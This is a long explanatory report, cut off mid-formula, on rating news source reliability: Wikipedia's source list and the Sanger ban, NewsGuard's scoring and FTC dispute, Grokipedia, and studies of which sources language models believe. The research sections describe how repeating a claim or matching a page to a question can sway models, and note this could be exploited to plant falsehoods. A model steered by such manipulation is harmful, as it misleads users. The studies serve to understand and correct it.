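Even a fair count wouldn't show whether editors mark outlets down for their politics or the right-leaning outlets on the list are less accurate, since either would produce a gap. Telling these apart would require a measure of accuracy that doesn't depend on Wikipedia. *Language-Agnostic Modeling of Source Reliability on Wikipedia* (2024) considered using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. These covered only 272 of the paper's 1,156 sources from Wikipedia's list and agreed only weakly with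 the editors' ratings. But the editors rate Media Bias/Fact Check as generally unreliable, so the disagreement doesn't show which of the two is wrong.

The political scientist Sverrir Steinsson argued in 2023 that rating sources had led Wikipedia to take sides against pseudoscience and conspiracy theories, which made it look liberal in American politics. Editors more sympathetic to such views, or to conservatism, grew unhappy, and some left. Their departure may have made later discussions more one-sided, regardless of who was right in the earlier ones.

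The Indian site OpIndia, which Wikipedia has blacklisted, makes a more philosophical objection. *Times of India’s Wikipedia interview avoids tough questions* (2026) complains that sources count as reliable because Wikipedia says so, while Wikipedia counts as neutral because it uses those sources. This is too strong, since Wikipedia's policy also uses outside criteria, such as fact-checking and editorial oversight. But editors learn about an outlet's reputation largely from other outlets, so they have to trust some of them first. As in truth discovery, a community that started with different trusted sources could apply the same rules and produce a different list.

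### Who decides?

A discussion on the noticeboard can count as significant with only two participants, so a minor entry may reflect very few people's views. The journalist Ashley Rindsberg has called the whole list the creation of one influential editor. Major decisions involve far more people, as the one on the ADL did. The arguments stay in public archives, but readers usually can't find out who the participants are or what they know about the subject. Wikipedia also has no fixed scoring scheme, unlike the company NewsGuard, whose paid analysts score outlets against set criteria.

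Sanger, who left the project in 2002, has become its best-known critic. In Reason's *Can You Trust Wikipedia?* (2026), he said that the left had come to dominate the site, while Wales rejected the idea that "woke activists" had taken it over. In June 2026 Sanger proposed a group called WikiProject Intellectual Diversity, which would have sought broader sourcing and reconsidered the rules on reliable sources. According to OpIndia's *Wikipedia bans its co-founder from editing articles after his outspoken views* (2026), 113 editors made 396 comments on the proposal in about five days. They rejected it as mainly a means of lobbying.

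Editors then banned Sanger from the site. Business Standard's *A Wikipedia founder is barred from editing articles on the site* reports that he had publicized the project to his 93,000 followers on X, and that editors decided this broke the rule against canvassing. Sanger denies canvassing. Bandler (2026), in *Wikipedia bans co-founder indefinitely for promoting ‘anti-bias initiative’*, quotes him calling the process a "kangaroo court".

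Britta Gustafson, who has edited Wikipedia since its first months, defended the ban in Techdirt's *Wikipedia Banned Its Co-Founder Because Its Rules Mostly Work, Actually* (2026). She wrote that the proposal itself was allowed, but that recruiting followers to change the rules broke a safeguard for fair discussion. In her view, the existing rules allow balanced articles, which take research, patience and cooperation. She also acknowledged that many moderately controversial articles have glaring gaps in sourcing and neutrality.

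Goldman's guru argument supports the rule against canvassing, because a thousand people recruited by one person may add little independent judgment. The argument applies equally to long-standing editors who share an outlook. Excluding a campaigner stops him from packing a discussion, but it doesn't show that the people already there are a fair sample.

Members of Congress have pressed the Foundation as well. In 2025 a bipartisan group including Wasserman Schultz and Bacon asked it for data on disputes involving antisemitic or anti-Israel bias. That August, two Republican committee leaders opened an investigation into organized manipulation of articles (House Oversight Committee, *Comer and Mace Investigate Efforts to Manipulate Information on Wikipedia*, 2025). Their letter, published by the committee, cites a report by the ADL, which editors had downgraded as a source on this subject the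 year before. The ADL therefore had a stake in the matter, although that doesn't make its report wrong.

According to The Signpost (2025), Wikipedia's own newspaper, the House committee also asked for the names, IP addresses and activity logs of editors whom Wikipedia's arbitration committee had disciplined. The Foundation said it welcomed the opportunity to respond. JNS's *Six weeks after deadline, House panel still awaits bias, Jew-hatred materials* reports that the Foundation was still in contact with the House committee six weeks after the deadline but had not handed over everything requested. The Foundation also says it doesn't intervene in the community's ratings of sources.

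Sanger thinks people with power over articles should give their names, which would make conflicts of interest easier to spot. But this would also expose volunteers to retaliation. La Nación's *Wikipedia enfrenta ataques políticos, Musk la llama “wokopedia”* reports that repressive governments have sent editors to penal colonies.

### Other languages and undocumented communities

Wikipedia has editions in nearly 300 languages, and each sets its own rules. *A Comparative Study of Reference Reliability in Multiple Language Editions of Wikipedia* (2023) found a perennial sources list in only 12 of them. Editors were actively maintaining six of those lists, and the Persian one had 14 entries. The Persian edition relies heavily on Iranian state media, much of which English-language editors have deprecated. In 2022, a European Union task force found links to pro-Russian disinformation sites in five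 other editions, including the Spanish and Arabic ones, although English-language editors had blacklisted those sites.

The policy also disadvantages communities that few people have written about. Wikipedia shouldn't have an article on a subject without reliable, independent sources, and an editor's own experience doesn't count as a source. If a village's history survives only in its residents' memories, editors have nothing to cite until somebody records and publishes it. The Foundation aims to include knowledge that existing power structures have left out, but Cruz cites that goal in his letter as further evidence of left-wing bias.

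### Circular reporting

Circular reporting makes one unsupported claim look like two sources in agreement. Suppose someone writes in a Wikipedia article, without a citation, that a town's bridge opened in 1871, and a journalist copies the date into a newspaper story. Another editor later cites the story in the article, which now appears to have a reliable source for the date. If the journalist didn't check the date, the newspaper, like the guru's blind follower, adds no evidence for it.

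For this reason, Wikipedia's policy excludes its own articles as sources for other articles, along with websites that copy them and publications that rely on them. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, so editors should instead check that the sources an article cites support the claim, and cite those sources directly. The policy works only if somebody notices the copying, and newspapers don't always say where they found a date. But Wikipedia's edits are public, so a suspicious editor can at least check whether the claim was in the article before the newspaper printed it.

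### Grokipedia

In October 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that its chatbot Grok writes and edits. Readers can only suggest changes. The Indian Express article *ChatGPT cites Elon Musk’s Grokipedia as source multiple times* reports Musk's argument that an encyclopedia without human authors would be free of political bias. But Grok's judgments depend on its training and instructions, and xAI had rewritten Grok's instructions about the media several times in July 2025.

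Some of Grokipedia's articles are adaptations of Wikipedia's, so agreement between the two may be no more than copying. Their sources differ, however. *What did Elon change?* (2025) compared the citations in both encyclopedias using the perennial sources list:

| Share of all citations | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Generally reliable sources | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Generally unreliable sources | 2.9% | 5.4% |
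| Blacklisted sources | 0.04% | 0.1% |

Wikipedia has about 4.4 citations to generally reliable sources for each one to a generally unreliable source, and Grokipedia has about 1.4. These ratings come from Wikipedia, Grokipedia's rival, so the comparison could be unfair, but the researchers also found very low-quality sources in Grokipedia when they used ratings from outside Wikipedia. Neither comparison measures how many of Grokipedia's claims are false. Wikipedia's editors have since deprecated Grokipedia. Monakhova reports in *Grok снова начал проверять статьи в ИИ-энциклопедии Илона Маска* that Grok stopped updating Grokipedia's articles in April 2026 and later resumed.

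AI assistants cite Grokipedia, though far less often than Wikipedia. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia begins surfacing in AI citations, raising accuracy concerns* reports that, in Ahrefs' data on 13.6 million prompts, ChatGPT cited Grokipedia in more than 263,000 answers (about 1.9%) and the English-language Wikipedia in about 2.9 million (21%). Ahrefs also found Grokipedia in about 8,600 answers from Google's Gemini but only two from Perplexity. A later Ahrefs count, in Everything-PR's *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), found 24.9 million AI citations of Wikipedia and 356,200 of Grokipedia, a ratio of about 70 to 1. The earlier ratio was 11 to 1, but the two counts may cover different assistants and prompts, so Grokipedia's share hasn't necessarily fallen.

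Assistants mostly use Grokipedia for narrow factual questions, on which there may be few other pages. In a test by the Guardian, GPT-5.2 cited Grokipedia nine times in answers to more than a dozen questions. It did so on more obscure matters, but not when the testers tried to make it repeat well-known falsehoods, such as claims about the January 6 attack on the US Capitol. One answer repeated a debunked claim about the historian Richard Evans's work as an expert witness in the trial involving David Irving, a Holocaust denier.

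OpenAI replied that ChatGPT shows its sources so users can judge them. A user who follows a link to Grokipedia finds a polished encyclopedia article marked as fact-checked by Grok. Taha Yasseri, a professor of technology and society at Trinity College Dublin, warns in The News International's *ChatGPT and Google Gemini increasingly cite Elon Musk’s Grokipedia* that people easily mistake fluency for reliability.

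## NewsGuard: paid analysts score outlets against fixed criteria

Unlike Wikipedia, the New York company NewsGuard pays journalists to rate outlets. It scores each outlet out of 100 on nine fixed criteria. Steven Brill, the founder of Court TV, and Gordon Crovitz, a former publisher of The Wall Street Journal, started the company in 2018. NewsGuard's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened a lawsuit against a US regulator, states that the company has rated 38,742 sources, including 12,765 websites.

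Readers can pay $4.95 a month to see the scores next to links in their search results. But much of NewsGuard's business comes from firms that advise advertisers on where to place ads, and from AI companies looking for reliable information, according to WTOP News' *A media-rating company says a Trump agency is threatening its livelihood* (2026).

### How the score works

NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria*, last updated in April 2026, gives the criteria and their weights. A site gets all the points for a criterion or none. The company concedes that this can make scores less precise, but thinks partial credit isn't feasible when people have to rate thousands of sites. The table applies the criteria to two invented outlets. The Harbour Gazette is an accurate local site whose owner, editor and writers are anonymous, and which has published no corrections for a year. The Lantern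 has a named owner and staff, but regularly publishes false stories about medicine.

| Criterion | Points | Harbour Gazette | The Lantern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not publish false or egregiously misleading content at a significant level | 22 | 22 | 0 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Has effective practices for correcting errors | 12.5 | 0 | 12.5 |
| Handles the difference between news and opinion responsibly | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
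| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Clearly labels advertising | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Reveals who is in charge | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Names its writers, with contact or biographical details | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| **Total** | **100** | **70** | **60** |

Both outlets score between 60 and 74, which NewsGuard labels "Credible with Exceptions". Sites from 75 to 99 are "Generally Credible", and only a site that passes every criterion has "High Credibility". Below 60, NewsGuard calls a site unreliable and tells readers to proceed with caution, or with "maximum caution" below 40. Researchers often use the same cutoff of 60. *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search*, for example, counts every site with a score of 60 or more as reliable, which would include the Lantern.

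A real site like Lantern would probably score lower, because leaving significant falsehoods uncorrected is one of the listed reasons for failing the criterion on corrections. Losing those 12.5 points would bring its score down to 47.5. The first two criteria also overlap. Failing the first is a listed reason for failing the second, so a site can lose 40 points from one finding of false content.

A site without advertising still gets the points for labelling advertisements. Satirical sites get a description but no score, so their jokes aren't treated as false reports. Platforms that mainly host unvetted user posts also get no score.

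If an analyst thinks a site may fail a criterion, NewsGuard tries to contact the publisher before publishing the rating. It includes any relevant reply in the "Nutrition Label", a written report that explains the score with examples and names the analyst and editors. At least one senior editor and both chief executives review each label. Publishers can complain afterwards, and NewsGuard posts the complaints on its site. Wikipedia's editors, by contrast, may rate an outlet without contacting it.

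NewsGuard says that more than 2,000 websites have improved their practices after dealing with its analysts. These changes benefit readers, but a site can gain 7.5 points by adding a page about its owner without becoming more accurate.

### Process as a stand-in for accuracy

Only the first criterion directly covers whether a site publishes falsehoods. The ones on responsible reporting and headlines also concern accuracy to some extent, but the other six, worth 50 points, cover corrections, the labelling of opinion and advertising, and disclosure of who is behind the site. NewsGuard trusts a site more for meeting these six, which is reasonable because a named editor has a reputation to lose and a site that prints corrections must be checking some of its work.

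NewsGuard's criterion on corrections can penalize small, careful outlets, because a site can fail it for publishing no corrections in the past 12 months. Suppose a site runs 100 articles a year, each with an independent 1% chance of containing an error. The site would have nothing to correct in about 37% of years (0.99^100), and would lose 12.5 points in each of those years if NewsGuard applied the rule strictly. NewsGuard does give new sites some leniency.

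The odd weights make it possible to work out part of a site's results from its total. All the weights except 22 and 18 are multiples of 2.5. If a total is also a multiple of 2.5, the site must have passed both of the first two criteria or failed both. If it is 2 more than a multiple of 2.5, the site passed the first and failed the second. Truthdig's *Trump's FTC Wages War on Media Criticism* gives scores to try this on:

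| Outlet | Score | False content (22) | Responsible reporting (18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Review | 92.5 | Passed | Passed |
| CNN | 80 | Passed | Passed |
| Fox News | 69.5 | Passed | Failed |
| MS NOW (formerly MSNBC) | 49.5 | Passed | Failed |
| Newsmax | 20 | Failed | Failed |

Fox News and MS NOW therefore have the same results on the two criteria closest to accuracy, and their 20-point difference comes entirely from the other seven. Anyone who uses the totals to decide which network's factual claims to believe is misreading them.

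Unlike Wikipedia's editors, NewsGuard gives a website one score for all the topics it covers. Consortium News, a left-leaning site that scored 47.5, sued over this in 2023. Reason's *Federal Judge Tosses Defamation Lawsuit Against NewsGuard* (2025) quotes the site's complaint that NewsGuard disputed five commentaries on Ukraine and Syria but put a warning on more than 20,000 articles and videos.

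Five items out of 20,000 is 0.025%, but that is only the share NewsGuard disputed, and nobody knows the error rate in the rest. A warning seems fair for readers of the site's Ukraine coverage, and Reason thought the disputed claims were bad, but the warning is less informative for an article on another subject. A federal court dismissed the case in March 2025, holding that the ratings were protected editorial opinion. An opinion can be well founded, but customers who load the scores into software are treating them as measurements.

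### Agreement between rating bodies

Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023), in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, compared ratings from different organizations and found that they largely agreed, which would be unlikely if NewsGuard's judgments were arbitrary. They also combined the ratings into a single set covering more than 11,000 news domains.

A high correlation still leaves room for serious disagreement. Researchers often measure agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two raters put the outlets in the same order and −1 if their orders are exact opposites. With n outlets and no ties, it equals

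1 − 6D / (n(n² − 1))

where D is the sum of the squared differences between each outlet's two ranks. Suppose two raters rank ten outlets. They agree on the best three and the worst three but put the middle four in opposite orders. The differences in the middle are 3, 1, 1 and 3, so D = 9 + 1 + 1 + 9 = 20, and the correlation is 1 − 120/990 = 0.88. The raters look as if they agree closely, yet they disagree about every pair of outlets in the middle.

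Political arguments tend to be about those middle outlets. Wikipedia's editors rate MSNBC above Fox News on politics, and CNN above National Review. NewsGuard puts both pairs in the opposite order. Raters also disagree about Consortium News. According to Reason, the website Media Bias/Fact Check considers it mostly factual, with medium credibility, while another rating company, Ad Fontes Media, calls it unreliable.

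Even complete agreement wouldn't prove that the ratings track accuracy, because the raters may share a standard. In *Evaluation of Reliability Criteria for News Publishers with Large Language Models*, Pratelli, Bianchi and colleagues (2025) note that NewsGuard's criteria correspond strongly to those of the Global Disinformation Index, a nonprofit rater, although their names and definitions differ. Two raters that both reward bylines and corrections will tend to give similar scores whether or not those practices go with accuracy, so they are in effect running one test, like Barnett's chicken sexers. Raters may also rely on the same fact-checkers.

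A more direct test would be to pick articles at random from each outlet, have people who don't know the source check the claims, and compare each outlet's error rate with its score. This would be expensive, and the checkers would still have to decide which evidence to trust, but they wouldn't give an outlet credit for disclosing who owns it.

### What readers do

Ordinary readers could also rate news sources. Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, who later worked with Lin on the comparison, tested this idea in *Fighting misinformation on social media using crowdsourced judgments of news source quality* (2019). In two experiments, nearly 2,000 Americans rated how much they trusted 60 news sources, including mainstream outlets, highly partisan sites and sites that published fabricated news.

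Both Democrats and Republicans trusted the mainstream outlets more than the other two groups of outlets. The gap was smaller among Republicans, mostly because they trusted the mainstream outlets less. When Pennycook and Rand gave the two parties equal weight, the crowd's ratings correlated at 0.90 with those of professional fact-checkers.

That is impressive for people with no training, but the choice of outlets probably helped, since established newspapers are easy to tell from fake news sites. The crowd also did much worse when the researchers left out ratings from people who didn't know the outlet. Unfamiliarity was a useful signal because most people haven't heard of any given fake news site. But it also counts against good outlets that are new or specialized, whereas an analyst who reads the site can give it a high score.

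Heuer and Glassman (2024), in *Reliability Criteria for News Websites*, studied how people reach such judgments. They had participants in two countries think aloud while assessing live news websites, and interviewed them. The experts were professional journalists. The lay participants were members of the state parliament in Bremen, Germany, so their politics were known and varied. Legislators are hardly typical readers, though, and Heuer and Glassman acknowledge that people with degrees are heavily overrepresented in parliaments.

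Heuer and Glassman consider six of the study's 11 criteria difficult to manipulate: content, political alignment, authors, professional standards, the sources used and the site's reputation. The other five are writing style, self-description, advertisements, ownership and website design. By this division, a dishonest publisher could fairly easily meet NewsGuard's criteria for disclosing ownership and labelling advertising, which are worth up to 15 points, although NewsGuard's analysts check what they can. Heuer and Glassman also object that NewsGuard's criteria, though widely used, have no empirical basis.

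Political alignment can be a useful warning or an excuse for dismissing the other side. Heuer and Glassman review earlier research with mixed findings. In one study, users of the crowdsourced fact-checking programme on Twitter, now X, tended to challenge posts by people they disagreed with politically. In another, how plausible people found a headline didn't depend on whether it suited their politics. Weighting the parties equally, as in the 2019 experiment, prevents the larger one from outvoting the smaller one, but it doesn't remove a bias that both share.

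### Language models as raters

Pratelli and colleagues say that human analysts take months to evaluate a single source, including the time spent training them, and the outlet may have changed by then. A language model could rate thousands of outlets in a day.

In an early test, Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer gave ChatGPT 3.5 only the names of more than 7,000 outlets and asked it to rate each from 0 to 1. Pratelli and colleagues report that the rank correlation with human experts' ratings was 0.54, well above chance but far below the 0.88 between the two raters who disagreed about the middle of the list. The model couldn't inspect the sites, so it was probably repeating each outlet's reputation in its training text.

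Yang and Menczer later tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings by Large Language Models* (2025). The models agreed more closely with one another than with the human experts, perhaps because they had learned from much the same text, so a vote among several models would add less than it appears to. In their default settings, the models also favoured liberal American outlets compared with the experts' ratings, though part of this measured lean could come from the experts themselves. Telling a model to adopt a party's viewpoint shifted its ratings towards that party. Newer models have replaced all nine, but the effect of an assigned viewpoint still matters for any developer who writes a system prompt.

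Pratelli and colleagues asked a model and three experienced annotators narrower questions about 352 Italian news articles, such as whether each article targeted a person or group negatively. The 6,081 annotations covered six criteria. Agreement between the model and the experts was good on the type of article, on whether it opened with a factual summary and on negative targeting, but only fair on bias and sensational language. The model could also help settle disagreements among the experts, particularly over negative targeting.

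Answers to narrow questions are easier to check than an overall score, because a person can look up the sentence that led to each answer. But none of these five questions covers whether the article is true. The researchers also left out criteria such as ownership, funding and editorial independence, because an article's text doesn't normally contain that information. A rating company could use such a model to go through more articles, but it would still need a person, or a model with search tools, to investigate the publisher and check the facts.

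### A consumer service or a means of suppression?

NewsGuard says it gives people information and leaves the decision to them. In a statement quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Drops NewsGuard Probe After Yearlong Dispute* (2026), it denies that its work involves "any censorship or blocking of speech at all". It also argues that advertisers need ratings because software places their ads. An average automated campaign runs on 44,000 websites, far more than an advertiser could inspect.

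Critics reply that a low score can cost an outlet its income. Newsmax's *Megamergers Omnicom, IPG Mum About NewsGuard Bias* (2025) says advertising agencies have used the ratings to keep money from conservative media. Newsmax complains that The Washington Post has a perfect score of 100 despite what Newsmax calls faulty reporting on the origins of COVID-19 and on Hunter Biden's laptop. It also cites three studies by the Media Research Center, a conservative group, in which liberal outlets had significantly higher ratings than conservative ones.

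The complaint about the Post is partly based on a misreading of the score, since a site can make major mistakes and still pass every criterion if it generally corrects them quickly and openly. The difference in averages is stronger evidence of bias, but like the counts of outlets on Wikipedia's list, it could also reflect real differences in practice. NewsGuard's defence is also inconclusive. NewsGuard lists pairs of outlets in which the right-leaning one scores higher, but it chose the pairs. It also mentions that two advocacy groups accused it of opposite biases within a few months, but one of them could have been right.

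In May 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, demanded records from NewsGuard going back to the company's founding. The FTC, under its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is pursuing a theory of collusion, in which competing agencies may break the law by agreeing to avoid the same websites, even though any advertiser is free to avoid a site on its own. It alleges that the largest agencies set a common "Brand Safety Floor" from 2018, and that firms like NewsGuard used the label "misinformation" to promote defunding disfavoured political views.

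NewsGuard sued in February 2026, calling the investigation retaliation for its journalism. It pointed out that Ferguson had written in November 2024, before he became chairman, that NewsGuard "led collusive ad-boycotts". In *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*, Ferguson replied that officials commonly announce their priorities, and that NewsGuard was one of 17 recipients of such demands, and the other 16 had not published the same things. NewsGuard put its legal costs at more than 28% of its revenue from the advertising services under investigation. Ferguson answered that every such investigation costs its targets money. In a similar case brought by the liberal group Media Matters, a federal court found "retaliatory animus" and blocked the FTC's demand. The FTC appealed the ruling.

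The larger threat to NewsGuard's business is a condition the FTC attached to the merger of two advertising groups, Omnicom and IPG. The merged company may not agree with third parties to direct advertising according to political or ideological viewpoints. In September 2025, after comments from Newsmax and others, the FTC expanded its definition of such viewpoints to include "viewpoints as to the veracity of news reporting" and "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics". NewsGuard says this effectively bars Omnicom from using its ratings. Ferguson replies that the order doesn't name NewsGuard and applies equally to other raters.

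The case against collusion doesn't depend on whether the ratings are accurate, since agencies could collude over an accurate list. But the condition covers more than collusion between agencies, because an agreement with a rating company alone could break it. It also classes every judgment about the truth of a news report as a political or ideological viewpoint. Some disputes about truth are political, but whether a newspaper invented a quotation usually isn't. At least in the later settlements with other agencies, the condition allows such criteria if an advertiser explicitly asks for them.

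Those settlements, with WPP, Publicis and Dentsu, came in April 2026. According to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*, the FTC then withdrew its demand for records, saying it no longer needed them. NewsGuard replied that the settlements made its position worse. Judge Dabney Friedrich refused to temporarily block the FTC's actions because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm. NewsGuard appealed. Havas later settled too, so the FTC now has orders covering all the "Big Six" agencies.

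In August, the FTC told the appeals court that neither the withdrawn demand nor the merger terms had caused irreparable harm (Perlman, 2026, *FTC Tells DC Circ. No Harm From Dropped NewsGuard Probe*). The court heard the case on October 6. The judges questioned NewsGuard's lawyer, Robert Corn-Revere, about the harm (Perlman, 2026, *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*). Corn-Revere argued that the First Amendment "restrains governmental actors and protects private ones" (MediaPost, 2026, *NewsGuard Presses Bid To Block FTC From Enforcing Omnicom-IPG Merger Condition*). The court had apparently not ruled by early December.

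### Ratings inside AI products

The FTC's orders bind advertising agencies, so AI companies can still buy the ratings. NewsGuard also sells a machine-readable feed of false claims, called "False Claim Fingerprints". It says each entry comes with evidence, web addresses and keywords. A model could check a retrieved page against this feed to catch a known falsehood, even on a site with a good score.

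NewsGuard also audits chatbots for false claims, a problem for which it sells a remedy. Its audits may be sound, but by Goldman's criteria, readers should know about this financial interest.

Coverage is a more practical limit for open web search. NewsGuard has rated 12,765 websites, mostly news sites, which is about 0.2% of the number that Google's researchers scored for Knowledge-Based Trust in 2015 (5.6 million). A search on an obscure question may therefore return pages that no analyst has rated, and the developer has to decide whether to treat them as good, bad or unknown.

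If a chatbot silently drops low-scoring sites, its users can't open the label, read the publisher's reply or follow the link anyway, as they could if they saw the score next to the link. With a cut-off of 60, the chatbot would discard MS NOW, which passed the criterion on false content, and keep the Lantern, which failed it.

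## Which sources language models believe when documents conflict

A search on a disputed question may return a government page, a newspaper article and a social media post that contradict one another. Unless the developer supplies ratings like NewsGuard's, the model resolves the conflict using habits it learned in training. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, measured these habits in 13 models that anyone can download. They call the habits source preferences, but stress that the term describes only how a model's answers change depending on the source given for the information, and doesn't imply that the model has preferences of its own.

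### Conflicting facts about invented people

Real examples would have made these habits hard to isolate, because a model may choose a newspaper's claim based on the newspaper's politics or on facts it learned in training. Schuster and colleagues therefore used fictional people, buildings, events and products. They paired a detail, such as Sarah Kim's date of birth, with an equally plausible alternative. In one pair of tables, the first gives the date as October 15, 1986, and the second as August 14, 1987. The set has 7,440 such pairs.

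The sources are fictional too. The researchers put invented place names into common newspaper titles and made up government agencies such as the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights. Social media users have names like @GrantedMortal7505, and private individuals have common American names. In a separate check, every model recognized the type of source at least 98% of the time.

The model reads two tables, A and B, and answers a question about the disputed detail with a single letter. Let C be the tables without sources, and C′ the same tables with a source named above each. P(A | C) is the probability that the model gives to answer A, as a share of the total for A and B. The source preference is

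P(A | C′) − P(A | C)

Suppose a model gives the date in table A a probability of 55% when it sees no sources, and 70% when table A comes from a civil registry and table B from a social media user. Its preference for the registry is then 15 percentage points. Subtracting the 55% removes any tendency to favour one date regardless of source. Many models also favour a table because of its position, so the researchers ran each pair in both orders and averaged the results.

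### Institutions before individuals

All 13 models favoured a table with a named source over one marked "No source available". Among the named sources, the overall ranking put governments first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users last. Eleven models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. Agreement between the models' rankings was 0.74 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (identical). The models also tended to favour newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers. A person's age, sex or academic title made little difference.

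A ranking doesn't show how strong a preference is. Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models, favoured a government source over no source by 29.6 points, but over a social media user by only 3.4. Whether a source was named above the table seems to have affected this model's choice much more than which source it was.

The design may also have favoured governments. The researchers matched each agency to its subject, so the source for facts about a person, for example, was a civil registry, which is a good authority on dates of birth. The models may therefore have been responding partly to the agency's relevant expertise, and they might trust a tax authority's page about a painting less.

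Most models still favoured institutions when they did not have to pick a table. In another test, the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", arguably the right response when two equally plausible tables conflict and neither has a source. Eight of the 13 models gave this option an average probability below 10%, and only one gave it more than 50%. Naming the sources usually changed these probabilities very little, and 11 models still ranked the sources in the same order.

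### The same claim twice

The researchers then took a conflict between a government agency and a social media user, and strengthened the user's side in three ways:

| Social media side of the conflict | Average change in preference |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables, each from a different user | 33.9 points |
| One table that names both users | 6.2 points |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 points |

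The models still favoured the government when one table named two users. But all of them switched to the user's claim when the same user's table appeared twice, even though the repetition added no new source.

A careful reader would do nearly the opposite, because a second independent witness adds evidence and a repetition adds none, as the arithmetic of copied sources showed. Here the repetition alone had an effect of about 30 points. Adding a second user had an effect of about 6, or about 4 if the text already appeared twice (33.9 − 30.0). The subtraction is rough because the figures are averages of absolute changes, but repetition clearly accounted for most of the effect. Most models even favoured an unattributed table that appeared twice over a single table with a named source.

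People have a similar weakness, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. A statement seems more accurate to them if they have seen or heard it before.

Repetition is common in retrieval. News sites reprint agency reports, and a system that splits pages into overlapping passages can retrieve the same sentence twice. Someone who publishes one false claim on many pages could exploit the bias without making any of them look respectable. Removing duplicates would have solved the problem in this experiment, but Schuster and colleagues point out that duplicates are much harder to identify in real systems. They also warn against removing duplicates without regard to the source. If two laboratories independently report the same figure, for instance, their reports are not duplicates.

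### Retraining a model to discount repetition

Schuster and colleagues first tried telling the models to assess the credibility of the sources behind each answer and not to let simple repetition influence the choice. This weakened the bias, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking.

They then retrained Gemma-3-4B, using a frozen copy of the model as a teacher and a trainable copy as a student. Each training example has a version U, in which both tables appear once, and a version R, in which one of them appears twice. Training minimizes

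0.2 × D(teacher on U, student on U) + 0.8 × D(teacher on U, student on R)

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of answer probabilities are, and is zero if they are identical. The first term keeps the student's ordinary answers close to the teacher's. The second teaches the student to answer as if the repeated table had appeared only once.

The training examples involved only newspapers and private individuals. The researchers tested the student on governments and social media users, and added a prompt telling it to consider the sources' credibility:

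| Conflict | Effect of repetition, before | After | Preference for government, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government and no source | 45.9 | 9.6 | 29.6 | 21.5 |
| Government and social media | 33.2 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 9.1 |

The effect of repetition fell by 79% in the first case and 78% in the second, so what the student learned also applied to kinds of source it had not seen in training. But the researchers tested this on only one small model. The method also treats the teacher's original preferences as correct, so it would preserve any bad ones.

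The study tested older model families, such as Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, which had to answer with one letter without reasoning first. A model that writes out its reasoning might notice that two tables are identical. The 30-point figure is therefore a poor estimate for current assistants, though other studies show that source names still affect newer models.

### Names, relevance and style

An earlier study, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024), found that some familiar marks of a good source had little effect on which passages models' answers followed. The researchers collected web passages that gave opposite answers to contested questions, such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer. They showed a model one passage from each side and recorded which one its answer agreed with. A passage's win rate is the share of these pairings in which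 the model's answer agreed with it.

Adding an opening line that said the text was about the question substantially raised how often models believed it over a conflicting text. Adding scientific references or making the text more confident had little effect, or even made models believe it less often. This makes models easy to manipulate, since anyone can write a page that closely matches a question.

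Wan and colleagues used models from 2023 and left out the pages' web addresses, so they tested the effect of how a passage was written, not who published it. Their results therefore don't conflict with those of newer experiments, in which adding the publisher's name considerably affected which sources the models believed.

For *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026), Khan, Amani and colleagues gave each of twelve models two news stories with the same meaning, labelled with the names of different real outlets, and asked which had the higher journalistic standards. The larger models had strong preferences and largely agreed with one another. As with the models that rated news outlets, the agreement may come from shared training data.

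Some of the preferences were sensible. Models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when its name appeared on health papers, but 19% of the time on computer vision papers. Wikipedia's editors also judge a source's reliability by topic. Other preferences depended on superficial details. GPT-4.1-Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name, but 53% of the time under its X handle, @apfactcheck. If a model doesn't reliably connect a handle with its owner, it may give an impostor with a convincing handle some of the preference it gives the owner.

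In a more realistic test, Khan and colleagues used 3,855 news events from AllSides, a site that collects left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage of each event. Models had to choose one of the three articles. Swapping the outlets' names changed the choices noticeably, and models would select right-leaning articles labelled with the names of left-leaning or centrist outlets. Much of the apparent preference for left-leaning content was therefore a preference for particular outlets. As with the ratings on Wikipedia, the result doesn't show whether this preference is a political bias or reflects real differences in accuracy.

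How often an outlet's name appears near the phrase "journalistic standards" in training text did not explain the rankings either. Fox News, for example, ranked low even though it appears near the phrase more often than CNN and the BBC, which ranked high.

### Agents that search and choose

Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, tested more recent models, including GPT-5.6-Luna, Gemini-3.7-Flash and DeepSeek-v4-Flash. Twelve models, working as agents, searched the web, reasoned about the results, and selected products, hotels or research papers. These tasks show whether newer models still favour some sources when they can search and reason, but they don't involve conflicting facts.

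The researchers compared items from different sites that met the same requirements. They also rotated each list of results, so that they could compare two items in the same position. They then gave each site a rating β, set so that an average site has a rating of zero. When an item from the site competes with one from an average site, the probabilities of three outcomes are in these proportions:

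- **e^β:** the agent selects only the item from the site.
- **1:** it selects only the other item.
- **νe^(β/2):** it selects both or neither, where ν controls how common such ties are.

The site's preference score is the first probability minus the second:

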